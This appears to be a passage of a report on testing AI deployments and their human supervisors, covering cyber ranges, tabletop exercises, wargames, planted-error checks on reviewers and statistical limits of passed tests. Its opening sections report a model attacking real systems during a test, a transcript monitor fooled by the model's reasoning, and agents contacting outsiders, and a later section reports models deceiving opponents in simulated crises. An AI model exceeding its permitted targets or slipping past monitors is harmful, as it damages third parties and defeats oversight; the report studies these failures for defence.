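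Training choices also mattered. Anthropic had a few early exercises that rewarded a model for accepting defeat when a task was impossible. It left them out of the final version of Mythos 5, partly because of weak evidence that they made the model lazy, and employees found that version much more usable. Nobody was thinking about misconfigured ranges when making this choice, but it removed some protection against them. Anthropic now considers it a mistake that probably contributed to the model's behaviour.

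Monitoring had the same weakness as the refund approver, who relies on the agent's own summaries. Anthropic later checked whether one of its monitoring programs, which reviews transcripts after a session, would have caught Mythos 5. The program flagged only about 1% of the model's actions, because it treated everything as simulated based on the model's written reasoning. When Anthropic removed the reasoning and left only the actions and their results, the program flagged about 50%.

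Detection was slow and partly accidental. Anthropic started its review on 23 July, in response to OpenAI's disclosure, and told the affected organisations on 27 July. Its search of 141,006 runs missed the earliest incident, from January, which was found in August while staff were collecting transcripts for METR, an independent evaluation group. A wider scan of about 481 million transcripts found no others as serious. PyPI's automatic defences had removed the malicious package within an hour, long before anyone responsible for the test knew it existed.

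AISI was faster. On 28 July its security team noticed unusual data leaving a test machine and shut down the runs within about an hour. But the behaviour had begun three days earlier, and the team caught it through general security monitoring because nobody was watching the evaluation itself. AISI had judged open internet access an acceptable risk with earlier models and did not reconsider quickly enough as the models improved.

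### Realism, safety and repetition

AISI had a good reason to allow internet access, since human attackers use the internet and a model without it may look less capable than it is. But testers can load the range beforehand with most of the tools an attacker would download, and the model does not need to contact strangers to show whether it can take over a simulated company. Restricting access therefore seems well worth the small loss of realism. AISI is now building finer controls on what its ranges can reach and will require a justification for any internet access.

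Open access also makes results harder to repeat. At AISI, one agent left public messages offering to collaborate with others on the same challenge, and later agents found and reused the accounts it had created. Because those later runs started from a different position, AISI could not treat them as independent measurements. Human defenders cause a milder version of this problem because they remember earlier attacks. A bank could run its range automatically fifty times to find out how often an attack works, then bring in its staff for one day to see how they respond.

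A sealed range cannot show what a model would do if it knew that a target was real. Anthropic rebuilt the Mythos 5 incident as a simulation, and the model took a severely harmful action in about 80% of runs, compared with about 30% for two newer models. The newer models did so only after stating, correctly, that their surroundings were simulated, so their 30% rate cannot be assumed to hold for real targets. Testers could get closer to an answer by placing their own machine on the real internet, outside the permitted targets, so that a reckless model would attack only that machine.

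Realism can make a cyber range dangerous. If the bank's engineers copy the refund agent faithfully, they will also copy its settings, including the live ledger's address and password. If the range also has an open connection to that ledger, an exercise in posting duplicate refunds would pay real customers twice. Before the first exercise, someone should try to reach the live ledger from a machine inside the range.

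## What do tabletop exercises and wargames show?

A cyber range can measure how long the bank's defenders take to notice that someone has hijacked the refund agent, but it may not show whether the person who notices is allowed to switch the agent off. The bank can find that out with a tabletop exercise, in which it puts the people concerned in a room, describes the problem and asks what they would do. The exercise takes an afternoon and doesn't require a copy of the network. Its main weakness is that participants only describe their actions and don't carry them out.

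### How to design an exercise

The organisers start with a question, because it determines who has to attend. "Are we ready for an AI incident?" is too broad to answer. A narrower question would be "Could we stop a run of wrong refunds within an hour, at night?", and the organisers would need to invite the night staff to answer it.

Most participants play themselves, since the bank wants to know what its head of refunds thinks he has the authority to order. A facilitator runs the discussion and plays anyone who isn't there, such as a journalist. Someone else writes down who decided what, when, and based on what information.

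The organisers then write a story and divide it into injects, pieces of new information that the facilitator releases at planned moments. An inject should force a decision without telling the players more than they would really know. For example, the facilitator might tell them that the agent paid more refunds than usual last night, but not that an attacker has hijacked it, because a real team might need hours to work that out.

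After each inject, the players decide what to do, often under a time limit. It helps if they write down their answers before anyone speaks. Suppose the head of refunds and the head of IT each name the other as the person allowed to switch the agent off. In an open discussion, whoever spoke second might have agreed with the first, and nobody would have noticed that neither believed they had that authority.

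The debrief should take place the same day. The players review their decisions, list the gaps, and give each an owner and a deadline.

A wargame adds opponents. Two people from the fraud team could play the thieves from another room, while umpires decide what each side's moves achieve. The umpires can follow fixed rules, such as letting a batch of forged claims through on a die roll of five or six. This makes games comparable, but it leaves out any trick the rule-writers did not foresee. Umpires who use their own judgement can allow new tricks, but the result then depends partly on their opinions, such as whether they believe the approver reads every summary carefully.

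### A bad morning at the refund bank

This invented exercise tests whether the bank could stop a run of wrong payments and correct them. The agent normally pays about 900 claims overnight. The players are the head of refunds, the human approver, the head of IT, the engineer who looks after the ledger, a fraud manager, a lawyer and a press officer.

| Time in the story | Inject | Unknowns it exposes |
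|---|---|---|
| 06:50 | A clerk notices that the agent paid 2,600 refunds overnight | Who may switch the agent off, and whether that person is awake |
| 07:40 | The company that supplies the model replies that its service is working normally | Who has the records that would show the cause, and whether the contract obliges the supplier to help |
| 08:30 | The engineer finds that the ledger cannot reverse a refund after closing its books for the night | Whether the bank may take the money back from customers, and who can accept the loss |
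| 09:15 | The regulator calls to ask how many customers are affected and whether the payments have stopped | Who speaks for the bank, and whose figures are right |
| 10:00 | Customers with valid claims complain that nobody is paying them | Whether the bank can still do the work by hand |

The head of refunds responds to the first inject by ordering the agent's suspension. The head of IT says her night staff take orders only from their own duty manager, who has never heard of the agent. They need 35 minutes to settle this. If the agent made the 2,600 payments over nine hours, it was paying almost five claims a minute, so it pays about 170 more during the delay, most of them probably wrongly.

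The supplier's denial may be true, because the model could be working as before while the ledger fails to confirm payments and the agent repeats them. The players have to decide, without knowing the cause, whether to keep the agent switched off. They would learn more from this inject if someone from the supplier took part, because the facilitator can only guess how the supplier would behave.

The agent paid about 1,700 more refunds overnight than usual. At an average of £300, that is £510,000, not counting what it paid during the argument. The lawyer wants to write to the customers who received the money, but the approver points out that nobody yet knows which payments were wrong. When the regulator calls, the fraud manager is using 1,700 as the figure, the head of refunds is using 2,600, and the press officer has already told a newspaper that the problem affected "a small number" of people.

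In the last inject, the players learn the drawback of their first decision. The bank receives 4,000 claims a day and a clerk can handle thirty, so replacing the agent would take about 133 clerks, but the bank has only twelve. The players have to choose between leaving customers unpaid and restarting an agent they do not understand, perhaps with a limit much lower than £500.

The exercise does not check whether the players' beliefs about their technology are true. If the head of IT says that switching the agent off takes two minutes, the facilitator will normally accept it, so someone should test the claim on the range afterwards.

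### Exercises that governments and banks have held

CISA, the US cybersecurity agency, held the US government's first tabletop exercise on AI with private companies on 13 June 2024, and more than 50 AI experts took part, according to Akin Gump's *CISA, JCDC, Partners Conduct AI Tabletop Exercise* (2024). CISA simulated an attack involving a system that used AI, and the participants worked out how they would share information and respond together. CISA's *Joint Cyber Defense Collaborative (JCDC) Artificial Intelligence Cyber Tabletop Exercise Series* explains that the agency used the lessons to draft a playbook, then tested it in a second exercise with AI companies and operators of critical infrastructure that were adopting AI.

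CISA published the playbook in January 2025. It is voluntary and sets out what information companies can usefully share about an AI security incident. Using one exercise to find the gaps and another to test the remedy was sensible. The exercises produced a document, but it is unclear whether they improved anyone's response to a real incident. One way to find out would be to check whether companies used the playbook in the summer of 2026, when several developers' models broke into real systems during tests.

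Britain's financial authorities and industry jointly simulate disasters affecting the whole sector. An exercise in November 2018 showed that the sector had carried out the recommendations of the previous exercise, according to Markets Media's *Bank of England Sector Resilience Exercise* (2019). This is better evidence of change than most exercises offer, although it is the organisers' own judgement. The scenario in the Bank of England's *SIMEX 24* (2024) was an infrastructure failure so severe that the sector would have to shut down completely.

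The 2026 exercise, SIMEX26, simulated the disruption of a global cloud provider. Business Quarter reports that an industry group that the Bank of England and UK Finance have co-chaired ran it in October. The Bank aligned its 2026 operational stress test, the CORST, with the same scenario.

The Bank also scheduled an exercise for December 2026 on how the authorities would coordinate if several incidents involving the most capable AI models happened at once. Simultaneous incidents are worth practising in their own right because a plan that works for one incident can fail when two need the same people.

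In November 2025, 38 clearing houses around the world practised for the failure of an imaginary member they all shared, according to Regulation Tomorrow's *BoE publish key observations and findings from the 2025 CCP global international* (2026). They managed to run their procedures at the same time. But Financial Institutions News' *BoE publishes 2025 CCP Global Default Simulation findings* reports that experienced people were scarce, and that several clearing houses often needed the same specialists at once, such as traders to limit the losses. The clearing houses also lacked standard procedures and ways of communicating.

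A clearing house that practised alone might well have found enough traders. The clearing houses had to act out their plans together to discover the shortage, so this drill is some of the better evidence that joint exercises can reveal interaction failures. The three investment funds made the same kind of mistake when each planned to borrow from the same bank.

International exercises have produced fewer published findings. In April 2024, the G7 countries simulated a large cyberattack on their financial systems with 23 authorities, including finance ministries, according to Counter Terror Business' *G7 Cyber Expert Group carries out cross-border coordination exercise*. They held another exercise on 18 May 2026 to test improvements identified in earlier exercises. G7 Cyber Expert Group's *G7 2026 Cross Border Coordination Exercise (CBCE)* (2026) says the exercise "successfully concluded" and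 that the group will hold such simulations more often, but it does not describe any decision that went badly. The scenario was a general cyberattack, with no mention of AI.

After a meeting of finance ministers and central bank governors in Bangkok in October 2026, Japan's finance minister, Satsuki Katayama, announced that the G7 would hold joint exercises on AI-driven cyberattacks (Colliander, 2026, *AI-attacker mot banker ökar*). The organisers had not set a date, according to EconoTimes' *G7 Plans Tabletop Exercises on Artificial Intelligence Risks* (2026).

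Some exercises are much larger, such as Cyber Europe in June 2026, where about 5,000 experts took part in a simulation of attacks on railways and shipping that grew into a wider crisis. Digital Watch's *EU tests cyber crisis response for rail and maritime networks* (2026) calls the exercise the first EU-wide test of the crisis plan adopted in 2025.

Organisers have a reason to publish little, because a detailed list of gaps would help an attacker. But they also choose the scenario, run the exercise and judge the result. They could publish how many recommendations they made and how many the participants had carried out a year later. An attacker would learn almost nothing from those numbers.

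### Games about the future of AI

Some wargames deal with events that have never happened, so no player has experienced them. In Intelligence Rising, teams play governments and technology companies competing to develop advanced AI. They choose what to research and which policies to adopt, and the facilitators work out the consequences. Its players have come from government, companies and universities.

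Gruetzemacher, Avin and colleagues described patterns from 43 games played over four years in *Strategic Insights from Simulation Gaming of AI Race Dynamics* (2024). Races between teams tended to make the situation less stable. International agreements often emerged but then came under strain. Cybersecurity mattered a great deal because a team's lead is worth less if rivals can steal its technology. Unexpected crises could also change the course of a game.

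The facilitators drew these observations from running the games. People remember dramatic games better than dull ones, and facilitators who helped to design the rules may be more likely to notice the dynamics they expected. The 43 games also share those rules, so if the rules reward speed, players will race in game after game. This would show that the players understood the rules, but not that real governments would do the same.

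RAND, which ran the Cold War simulations, has also used the format for a shorter crisis. In Robot Insurgency, an exercise it described in 2025, players acted as senior US national security officials during a wave of damaging cyberattacks. They did not know at first whether the attacker was a foreign state, a criminal group or an AI system acting alone. The response they wanted depended heavily on who the attacker was, because a president can threaten a foreign government but has nobody to threaten if an AI system is acting alone.

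The refund bank faces a small version of this problem when its supplier denies fault. The players have to act before they know whether the cause is thieves, a faulty model or an old ledger. This is the hardest part of the exercise, and telling them the cause at the start would remove it.

Games can also shape forecasts. The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, held about 25 tabletop exercises while preparing *AI 2027*, its 2025 scenario of rapid AI progress. Players may well have suggested moves that the forecasters would have missed. But if forecasters write a game's starting conditions, its outcome is not independent support for their forecast.

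### Millennium Challenge 2002

The best-known dispute about a wargame is over what the organisers of Millennium Challenge 2002 did when the red team won. This US military exercise combined computer simulation with live forces. It cost about $250 million and involved 13,500 people, according to Micah Zenko's *Red Team* (2015). The blue side represented the United States. Paul Van Riper, a retired Marine Corps general, led the red side, which represented a hostile state in the Persian Gulf.

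Blue expected to listen in on Red's electronic communications. Van Riper sent orders by motorcycle courier instead, so there was little to intercept. When Blue's fleet approached, he attacked first, with a mass of missiles and small boats. In the simulation, the attack sank 16 American ships, including an aircraft carrier.

The organisers put the ships back, restarted the exercise and then restricted what Red could do. Red had to switch on air-defence radars where Blue could destroy them, and was not allowed to fire on aircraft bringing in Blue's troops. Van Riper stepped down as commander during the exercise, complaining that the organisers had scripted it to make Blue win. Blue won, and the military command in charge reported that the exercise had supported its new ideas about warfare.

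There was a reasonable case for restarting, because thousands of troops were waiting to practise operations that they could not have practised if the war had ended at the beginning. General Peter Pace, then vice-chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, asked whether it was better to be killed on the first day and do nothing for the next thirteen, or to be revived and get thirteen more days of experiment.

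His argument justifies the restart but not the way the command used the result. Once Red had to reveal its defences, the exercise could show whether Blue's troops could carry out their landings, but not whether Blue's plan would work against an enemy free to resist it. The command was trying to train its forces and test its ideas in the same event, and when the two purposes conflicted, it put the training first.

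Red sank 16 ships in a simulation whose results depended on how it modelled missiles and ship defences, and on where the exercise had placed the fleet, so the victory does not prove that a real fleet would have lost as many. But Red had found a weakness in Blue's assumptions that deserved investigation, and the restart made that weakness easier to overlook.

The bank could easily face the same choice. If the players acting as thieves empty the refund account in ten minutes, the facilitator still has seven people in the room for the rest of the afternoon. He can reasonably restart the exercise with a lower payment limit. But he should record the first result separately, and the bank should not later tell its board that it stopped the thieves.

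### Playing the same game many times

A single game shows only what one group did on one occasion. Other players, or the same players on another day, might have acted differently. Researchers who want to learn what causes players' decisions therefore run the same game with many groups and change one condition at a time. Reddie, Goldblum and colleagues argued for this approach in *Next-generation wargames* (2018) and suggested using online games to collect far more plays.

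*Hacking Nuclear Stability* (Schneider, Schechter and Shaffer, 2023) reports a repeated wargame with 580 players that tested whether cyber weapons aimed at an enemy's nuclear command systems would make nuclear war more likely. Some teams had a way to attack the other side's systems, some learned that their own were vulnerable, and the researchers compared what the teams did.

The games gave no sign that vulnerable systems create an immediate incentive to fire first, although many strategists had feared that a country would do so before it lost control of its weapons. Overconfidence was more dangerous, because teams with a cyber weapon tended to plan more aggressive attacks on the enemy's forces. Some vulnerable teams responded by delegating launch authority in advance or automating it, which could increase the risk of an accident. A single game could have suggested any of these patterns,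 but not shown which were common.

The bank could do something similar on a small scale. Suppose that 20 groups of staff play the refund exercise, and ten of them, chosen at random, receive a one-page rule on who may switch off the agent. Six of the ten groups without the rule take more than an hour to stop the payments, compared with one of the ten with it. Even if the rule made no difference, chance would produce a gap at least this large about 6% of the time. Twenty groups of seven people would require 140 employees, so most organisations will never have enough plays to measure anything except very large effects.

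Repeating a game also doesn't remove a flaw that every run shares. If the facilitator always gives the players accurate figures, more runs won't show what they would do with inaccurate ones.

### Language models as players

Language models can play a game hundreds of times for little money, which would solve the shortage of players if the models behaved like people. Lamparth and colleagues tested whether they do in *Human vs. Machine* (2024). They had teams drawn from 214 national security experts play through a fictional crisis between the United States and China, then gave language models the same scenario and compared the decisions.

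The models and the experts showed considerable agreement overall, but the models differed on individual actions and could be more aggressive. The results depended on which model the researchers used and on whether it decided for the team directly or first wrote out a discussion between the players. These discussions were poor, with what the researchers called a "farcical harmony" among the participants. Describing the simulated players as pacifists or as aggressive sociopaths did not significantly change the decisions.

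That last result is a particular problem for tabletop exercises. The bank wants to know what happens when a cautious lawyer disagrees with an impatient head of refunds, and it won't find out if a model plays both and they soon agree.

The models in that study are now old. *AI Arms and Influence* (2026), by Kenneth Payne of King's College London, pitted three newer ones against one another in 21 simulated nuclear crises: GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 3 Flash. At least one side used tactical nuclear weapons in 95% of the games, and no model chose to give way or withdraw. The models reasoned at length about their opponents' intentions and sometimes deceived them.

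Payne's study had no human players in the same game, so it cannot show how far the models differed from people. GPT-5.2 was fairly restrained in games without a fixed end but escalated sharply when it faced a deadline, so testing only one version of the game would have given the wrong idea of the model. Much more capable models have appeared since, and they may play differently.

Even a more humanlike model would provide less evidence than the number of games suggests, because all its plays share the same habits. A thousand plays by one model are closer to asking one person a thousand times than to asking a thousand people. The customers' agents that all withdrew deposits on the same day also shared habits.

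Models are more useful in roles where the bank needs ideas rather than a faithful imitation of a person. Before the exercise, a model playing the thief could propose fifty ways to cheat the refund agent, and the fraud team could pick the three that worry them most. The team loses only the time it takes to reject the poor suggestions. The bank can also use a copy of the real refund agent in that agent's role, because the players need to see how the model itself behaves.

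### Why a game cannot supply a probability

Suppose ten groups play the refund exercise and eight take more than an hour to stop the payments. This doesn't establish that the bank has an 80% chance of responding too slowly, and it provides even less basis for concluding anything about how likely the wrong payments are.

The organisers wrote the incident into the story, so the game gives no evidence of how likely it is. It gives some evidence of how quickly the bank would respond, but only with staff who were awake, had cleared their diaries and knew that something was about to go wrong. A real response could be much slower at night. It could also be faster than in the game, because people concentrate more when real money is at stake and don't have to pause for the facilitator.

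Another difficulty is that organisers pick scenarios that are dramatic, topical or easy to explain. Sellers (2026), in *G7 to war-game AI cyberattacks on banks as regulators sound systemic alarm*, notes that the planned G7 scenarios resemble catastrophes that insurers have modelled for years. Familiar disasters may well deserve the attention, but the share of exercises that feature AI attacks reflects what officials worry about and is weak evidence of how often such attacks will occur.

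If the head of refunds and the head of IT write down different names for the person who may stop the agent, the bank has a real gap in its procedures, however unlikely the scenario was. One game is enough to find that gap. But if a group handles five injects smoothly, that shows only that it had answers to those five.

Games are also a good way to find explanations that can be tested elsewhere. The 35-minute argument at the start of the refund exercise suggests that the night staff would stop the agent faster if they didn't have to ask anyone first. The bank could make that the rule, wait a month, and then have someone call the night desk unannounced at 3 a.m. to report many wrong refunds from a test copy of the agent, and time how long the staff take to stop it.

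## How are the people who supervise an AI system tested?

A phone call at 3 a.m. tests one decision by the night desk, but the refund bank's human approver makes perhaps two hundred decisions a day, and the bank counts him as a safeguard on all of them. Testers can plant errors among his ordinary cases and count how many he catches. *Human review*, from the Information Commissioner's Office (ICO), Britain's data protection regulator, suggests similar "mystery shopping exercises" that give reviewers deliberately misleading information.

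Ideally, testers plant false claims that the agent itself made, along with its summaries. If they have to invent some, the errors should be subtle. AuntMinnieEurope's *AI can mislead radiologists* describes a study in which researchers secretly changed 30% of an AI's mammogram ratings by one category, so that they were wrong but still plausible.

Suppose the testers add two bad claims a day and set the ledger to block payment if the approver lets one through. They also add claims they know to be valid, to see how many he wrongly stops. After 50 working days, he has caught 70 of the 100 bad claims they added, so the true share he catches is probably between 60% and 79%. If he had caught 14 of only 20, the range would be 46% to 88%, too wide to be much use.

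They can then vary the conditions, for example by randomly assigning the approver either 80 or 200 claims each day. EU rules let airport staff inspect X-ray images for only 20 minutes at a time, but *Measuring and Maintaining Performance in X-ray Baggage Inspection at Security Checkpoints* notes that little is known about how their performance changes over time. The bank would do better to measure its own approver's limit than to adopt one from another job.

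### Sensitivity and threshold

An approver who stops every claim catches every error, so his detection rate means little without his false-alarm rate. Signal detection theory uses both rates to separate sensitivity (d′), which is how well he can tell bad claims from good ones, from the response threshold, or criterion (c), which is how much evidence he requires before he stops a claim.

*Measuring the Human Contribution When AI Is Allowed* (2026) applies the standard formulas to people who check AI work. H is the share of errors they catch, F is the share of good items they wrongly flag, and z converts a share into a position on the normal curve (50% becomes 0, and 84% becomes about 1):

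d′ = z(H) − z(F)

c = −½ × [z(H) + z(F)]

Suppose that in January the approver catches 80% of bad claims and wrongly stops 10% of good ones. His sensitivity is 0.84 + 1.28 = 2.12 and his threshold is 0.22. In June he catches 50% of bad claims and wrongly stops 1.7% of good ones. His sensitivity is still 2.12, but his threshold has risen to 1.06. He can recognise a bad claim as well as before but wants more evidence before he stops one, so a course on spotting forged receipts would probably not help.

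The best threshold for stopping a claim depends on how common bad claims are and how much harm each kind of mistake does. If one claim in 100 is bad, and missing a bad claim does as much harm as stopping a good one, a reviewer should stop a claim only when the evidence is at least 99 times as likely to appear with a bad claim as with a good one. If missing a bad claim does 99 times as much harm as stopping a good one, the required ratio falls to 1. Demanding more evidence when errors are rare is usually sensible, but it is dangerous when a missed error would do great harm.

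### Why people miss rare errors

People seem to need stronger evidence before reporting something rare, even when a miss could be fatal. Evans, Birdwell and Wolfe (2013), in *If You Don't Find It Often, You Often Don't Find It*, slipped 50 mammograms with cancer and 50 without into a hospital screening service's normal work over nine months. About 1% of the cases the radiologists saw had cancer, including the planted ones, and they missed 30% of the planted cancers. Six of the radiologists later read the same 100 cases in a single session, in which half the cases had cancer, and missed 12% of the cancers. All six found seven of the 15 cancers that the service had missed.

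*The role of feedback in the low-prevalence effect* (Caruso, Fox and colleagues, 2026) combined 62 comparisons from 29 publications. When targets were rare, people's thresholds for reporting one rose sharply, but their ability to tell targets from non-targets did not reliably change. Small studies tended to report larger shifts in threshold, so the average shift may be too high. The shift was larger when people were told after each decision whether they had been right. Most of that feedback confirms that no target was there, so people probably learn not to expect one.

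A better model can therefore make its supervisor worse at catching errors. Suppose the agent wrongly approves 200 of 10,000 claims and the approver misses 30% of them, so 60 get through. A new model makes only ten such errors, but the approver now misses 60% of them, so six get through. The bank is much better off overall, but it would be wrong to assume that the approver still catches 70% of errors.

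Most attempts to help people catch rare targets have had disappointing results. *Individual differences predict low prevalence visual search performance* describes seven attempts by one team, including slowing people down and having them search in pairs. Only bursts of frequent targets with feedback helped, and they also increased false alarms. *Comparing Breast Screening Protocols* found that planting test cases did not improve sensitivity over having two people screen each case. Planted errors are therefore better established for measuring supervision than for improving it.

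### When the AI gives wrong advice

The approver also sees the agent's recommendation before he decides, which can create automation bias. *Augmentation or erosion?* describes a 2023 experiment in which Thomas Dratsch and colleagues asked 27 radiologists to rate 50 mammograms with suggestions they believed came from a new AI product. The first ten suggestions were correct, to build trust, but 12 of the next 40 were wrong. Inexperienced radiologists rated 79.7% of mammograms correctly when the suggestion was correct, but only 19.8% when it was wrong. For very experienced radiologists, the figures were 82.3% and 45.5%. The product was fictional, and few hospitals would keep a real one that was wrong 30% of the time.

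A randomised trial in Pakistan in 2025 tested whether doctors are still misled by wrong AI advice after training. *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* reports that 44 doctors, who had all taken a 20-hour course on using AI critically, diagnosed six written cases with optional advice from ChatGPT. For half the doctors, the researchers had put errors into three of the six recommendations. These doctors scored 73.3% on average, compared with 84.9% for the others. After statistical adjustment, the difference was 14 points.

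Half of the advice in the error group was sound, and NEJM Clinician's *When AI Steers Clinicians Wrong* reports that only about 70% of participants consulted ChatGPT at all. A doctor who read a wrong answer therefore probably lost much more than 14 points. But the comparison group had correct advice on every case, and no group worked without AI, so some of the gap may reflect help that the error group didn't receive rather than harm from the errors.

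A British study tracked the eye movements of mammogram readers as they went through 60 cases, first without AI and then with it (*Automation bias in action* (2026) is the conference summary). *Mammogram Interpretation and AI Automation Bias* (Hall, 2026) reports that in the cases where the AI missed a cancer, readers found 71% of the cancers by themselves but only 39% with the AI. They also searched those images less with the AI. In the cases where the AI flagged a cancer that wasn't there, readers correctly cleared 21% by themselves and 39% with the AI. The readers had little experience with AI and the test used one company's software, so the sizes of these effects may differ at other clinics.

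For the refund bank, this suggests that a false warning from the agent is less dangerous than a summary that doesn't flag a bad claim. So the testers should plant many errors in cases where the agent has raised no concern.

*A large language model for complex cardiology care* describes a randomised trial in which cardiologists found clinically significant fabrications in 6.5% of responses from AMIE, a medical AI. Cardiologists supervising the system usually identified these fabrications. But the count relied on what cardiologists reported, so it may leave out fabrications that nobody noticed. Testers can avoid this problem by planting errors, because they then know how many there are.

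### What airports learned

Airports were testing security officers with fake threats long before anyone supervised a language model. Software adds a picture of a gun or bomb to the X-ray image of a real bag, and the officer has to spot it and call for a search. GAO's *Aviation Security* (2016), a report by the US Congress's audit office, describes how the Transportation Security Administration (TSA) replaces pictures that officers nearly always find and reconsiders ones they often miss. In 2013, almost 14% of airports sent in no results. The TSA had also switched the feature off on some new machines for an extended period because the software was incompatible.

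The pictures can also look unrealistic. *How Realistic Is Threat Image Projection for X-ray Baggage Screening?* lists planted items that appear to pierce the heel of a shoe or float at an angle above neatly packed luggage. An officer who learns to spot these flaws will score well without getting better at finding bombs. A reviewer could spot forged refund claims just as easily if, for example, the testers always used the same typeface.

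Planted pictures test only the person at the screen. In 2015, government auditors posing as passengers tested whole airport checkpoints by trying to carry weapons and fake explosives through them. ABC News reported that they succeeded in 67 of 70 attempts (Fishel, Thomas and colleagues (2015), in *Undercover DHS Tests Find Security Failures at US Airports*). The official results are classified, but Roth (2015), the inspector general responsible, told Congress in *Statement of John Roth* that the auditors had no special training and that technology, procedures and people had all failed. He said that "the checkpoint must be considered as a single system". Planted claims therefore can't replace a red-team attack on the bank's whole refund process.

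When the TSA hired a contractor to repeat its own covert tests at 40 airports, officers did worse than they had with local testers. Several airports had struggled to find testers whom the officers wouldn't recognise, and one had used state and local government employees. The TSA concluded that its earlier pass rates were probably too high.

It also did not require local managers to act on the recommendations from these tests, and did not track whether they had. Zenko argues in *How Not to Red Team* that testing is pointless if no one is required to fix the problems it finds. GAO's *Aviation Security* follow-up in 2019 found that the tests had improved, but that a new process for fixing the weaknesses they revealed had not fully worked.

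### What simulated phishing shows about training

Many companies send their staff fake phishing emails and give a short lesson to anyone who clicks. *Understanding the Efficacy of Phishing Training in Practice* (Ho, Mirian and colleagues, 2025) studied this practice at UC San Diego Health, where more than 19,500 employees received simulated attacks over eight months. The health system randomly assigned each employee to one of four kinds of training or to a control group, which saw only an error page after clicking.

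On average, the trained groups clicked 1.7 percentage points less often than the control group. The choice of email mattered far more. Only 1.8% of recipients fell for a message about an Outlook password, while 30.8% fell for one about holiday policy. Without a control group, a company that sent the holiday message first and the password message later could have mistaken the difference for an effect of training.

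The benefit was small partly because people barely looked at the lessons. More than half of the sessions ended within ten seconds. Employees who completed interactive lessons were 19% less likely to click on a later email, but they may already have been more careful.

The bank should therefore give every approver planted errors of similar difficulty, and compare any training with no training. It should also be sceptical of showing a pop-up lesson after each missed error. The comparison with phishing is imperfect, however. An approver might take a lesson more seriously than a nurse who is reading email for some other purpose, because his job is to look for errors.

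### Is it fair to deceive the staff?

Planting errors deceives staff, who may reasonably resent it if the bank uses the results to dismiss people. Both hospital studies limited the deception. Evans and colleagues obtained written consent from the radiologists, who did not know which cases were planted. A radiologist who tried to file an abnormal report on a planted case learned then that it was a test. In San Diego, employees knew that simulated attacks happened but not when, and management assured them that the results would not affect their employment.

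The bank can tell its approvers that some claims will be planted, without saying which. It should also agree in advance on who will see each person's score. A fake holiday policy might be an effective lure, but it is unnecessary and would give staff a reason to distrust real announcements.

One objection to announcing the tests is that people watch more closely when they suspect one. The airport results support this, and it may also explain part of the mammography result, since the radiologists who missed only 12% of the cancers knew they were in a study. Evans and colleagues reply that radiologists should have been more motivated when the patients seemed real. They could not completely separate the effect of knowing about the study from the effect of seeing more cancers, because no clinic could make half of its patients have cancer.

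The objection is strongest against an occasional test that staff can recognise. If planted claims arrive every week and look like any others, the approver has to check every claim carefully to catch them. The score then measures how he works while the programme is running, and the bank should not rely on it after the programme ends.

### What should a failed test change?

The easiest response is to blame the approver and send him on a course. The pattern of his mistakes may point elsewhere.

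| Result | Likely problem | Possible change |
|---|---|---|
| One approver misses far more than colleagues given similar claims | The person | Individual training or a different job |
| Everyone misses errors that only the original receipt reveals | The interface | Show the receipt beside the summary |
| Misses rise on busy days | The workload | Fewer claims per person, or hold the excess until the next day |
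| Sensitivity is steady but the threshold has risen | Rare errors, or pressure to approve | Keep planting errors, and stop rewarding speed |
| Everyone misses the agent's errors even with time and evidence | Relying on review | Add a different safeguard or limit the agent |

Warning people about automation bias is unlikely to be enough. The EU's AI Act requires providers of high-risk systems to help human overseers stay aware of it, and *Automation Bias in the AI Act* (2025) identifies a considerable risk that providers will treat this as a duty to post a notice. The doctors in Pakistan had 20 hours of training and still did worse when the advice was wrong. Strong warnings can also make people reject good advice, which is another reason to count false alarms.

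Changes to the interface look more promising. *Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges* reports a 2026 randomised trial in which 72 doctors received ChatGPT's advice on six cases, three with planted errors. Half of the doctors also saw ChatGPT's general accuracy and a traffic-light rating of each answer, based on scores from three other language models. This group scored 7.6 points higher than the rest (plausible range 1.4 to 13.9). However, language models may catch planted errors more easily than mistakes they would also make. For example, if all three misclassified a forged receipt as genuine, the rating would be green.

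The bank could also ask the approver to decide before he sees the agent's recommendation, and send cases where the two disagree to a second person. *Beyond AI advice* (2026) argues for combining independent human and AI judgments instead of showing people the AI's advice. Deciding first takes more of the approver's time, since he can no longer skim a summary and click approve.

Sometimes no such change will be enough, and the bank will have to stop counting the review as a safeguard. Under the ICO's recruitment guidance, *Meaningful human involvement*, a decision counts as solely automated if a manager rubber-stamps an algorithm's rejection. The bank could lower the largest claim the agent may recommend paying, hold payments for a day, or have the ledger reject any refund without a matching purchase. If the approver still catches only 30% of the agent's errors, the bank should set those limits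 assuming that he will miss the other 70%.

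## What does a passed test prove?

Suppose the bank draws 300 claims at random from those it received last month, runs them through the agent, the approver and the ledger, and finds no wrong decisions. If the process got 1% of claims wrong, the chance of 300 clean results would be 0.99³⁰⁰, or about 5%, and at any higher failure rate it would be smaller. The bank can therefore be 95% confident that the failure rate is below about 1%. But it receives 4,000 claims a day, so a 1% failure rate would mean 10,000 wrong decisions in 250 days.

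The true rate may be much lower, or zero, but 300 claims are too few to show it. *R-BED* (2026), a framework for evaluating AI systems, calculates that 299 trials without a failure put the rate below 1%, and 2,995 put it below 0.1%. Aviation aims for no more than one catastrophic failure in a billion flight hours, according to *Bounding the Black Box* (2026). Showing this by testing alone would take about three billion hours without a failure, or 340,000 years of continuous flight, so engineers also have to analyse the design.

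Bounds on separate parts don't simply add up to a bound on the whole, as *Human-Centred, Risk-Constrained Evaluation of Financial Document Recognition* (2026) points out. If the bank calculates a 95% bound for each of ten parts, the chance that at least one bound is wrong could be as high as 50%. To be 95% confident that all ten bounds hold, it could calculate a 99.5% bound for each part, which takes 528 clean trials per part instead of 299.

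The calculation also assumes that the bank decided in advance to test 300 claims. Suppose it instead restarts the count after every failure, and its repairs fix nothing. With a failure rate of 1%, it will still get 300 clean results in a row after about 1,900 claims on average, which is half a day's supply, and it could then truthfully report 300 claims without an error.

*Controlling the Probability of Unknown Unknowns in Pre-Deployment Testing of AI Systems* (Li, Hays and colleagues, 2026) describes a method for putting an upper limit on the chance that the next session will contain a kind of failure nobody has seen yet. Developers can check the results after every trial and stop when they like. Li and colleagues tried the method on about 5,000 recorded sessions with coding agents, whose failures they had sorted into 538 kinds. It took 3,045 sessions on average to get the limit below 10%.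 The method counts a trivial new failure the same as a disastrous one, and Li and colleagues acknowledge that no amount of sampling can limit the expected harm if an extremely rare failure could do unlimited damage.

### Attackers and updates

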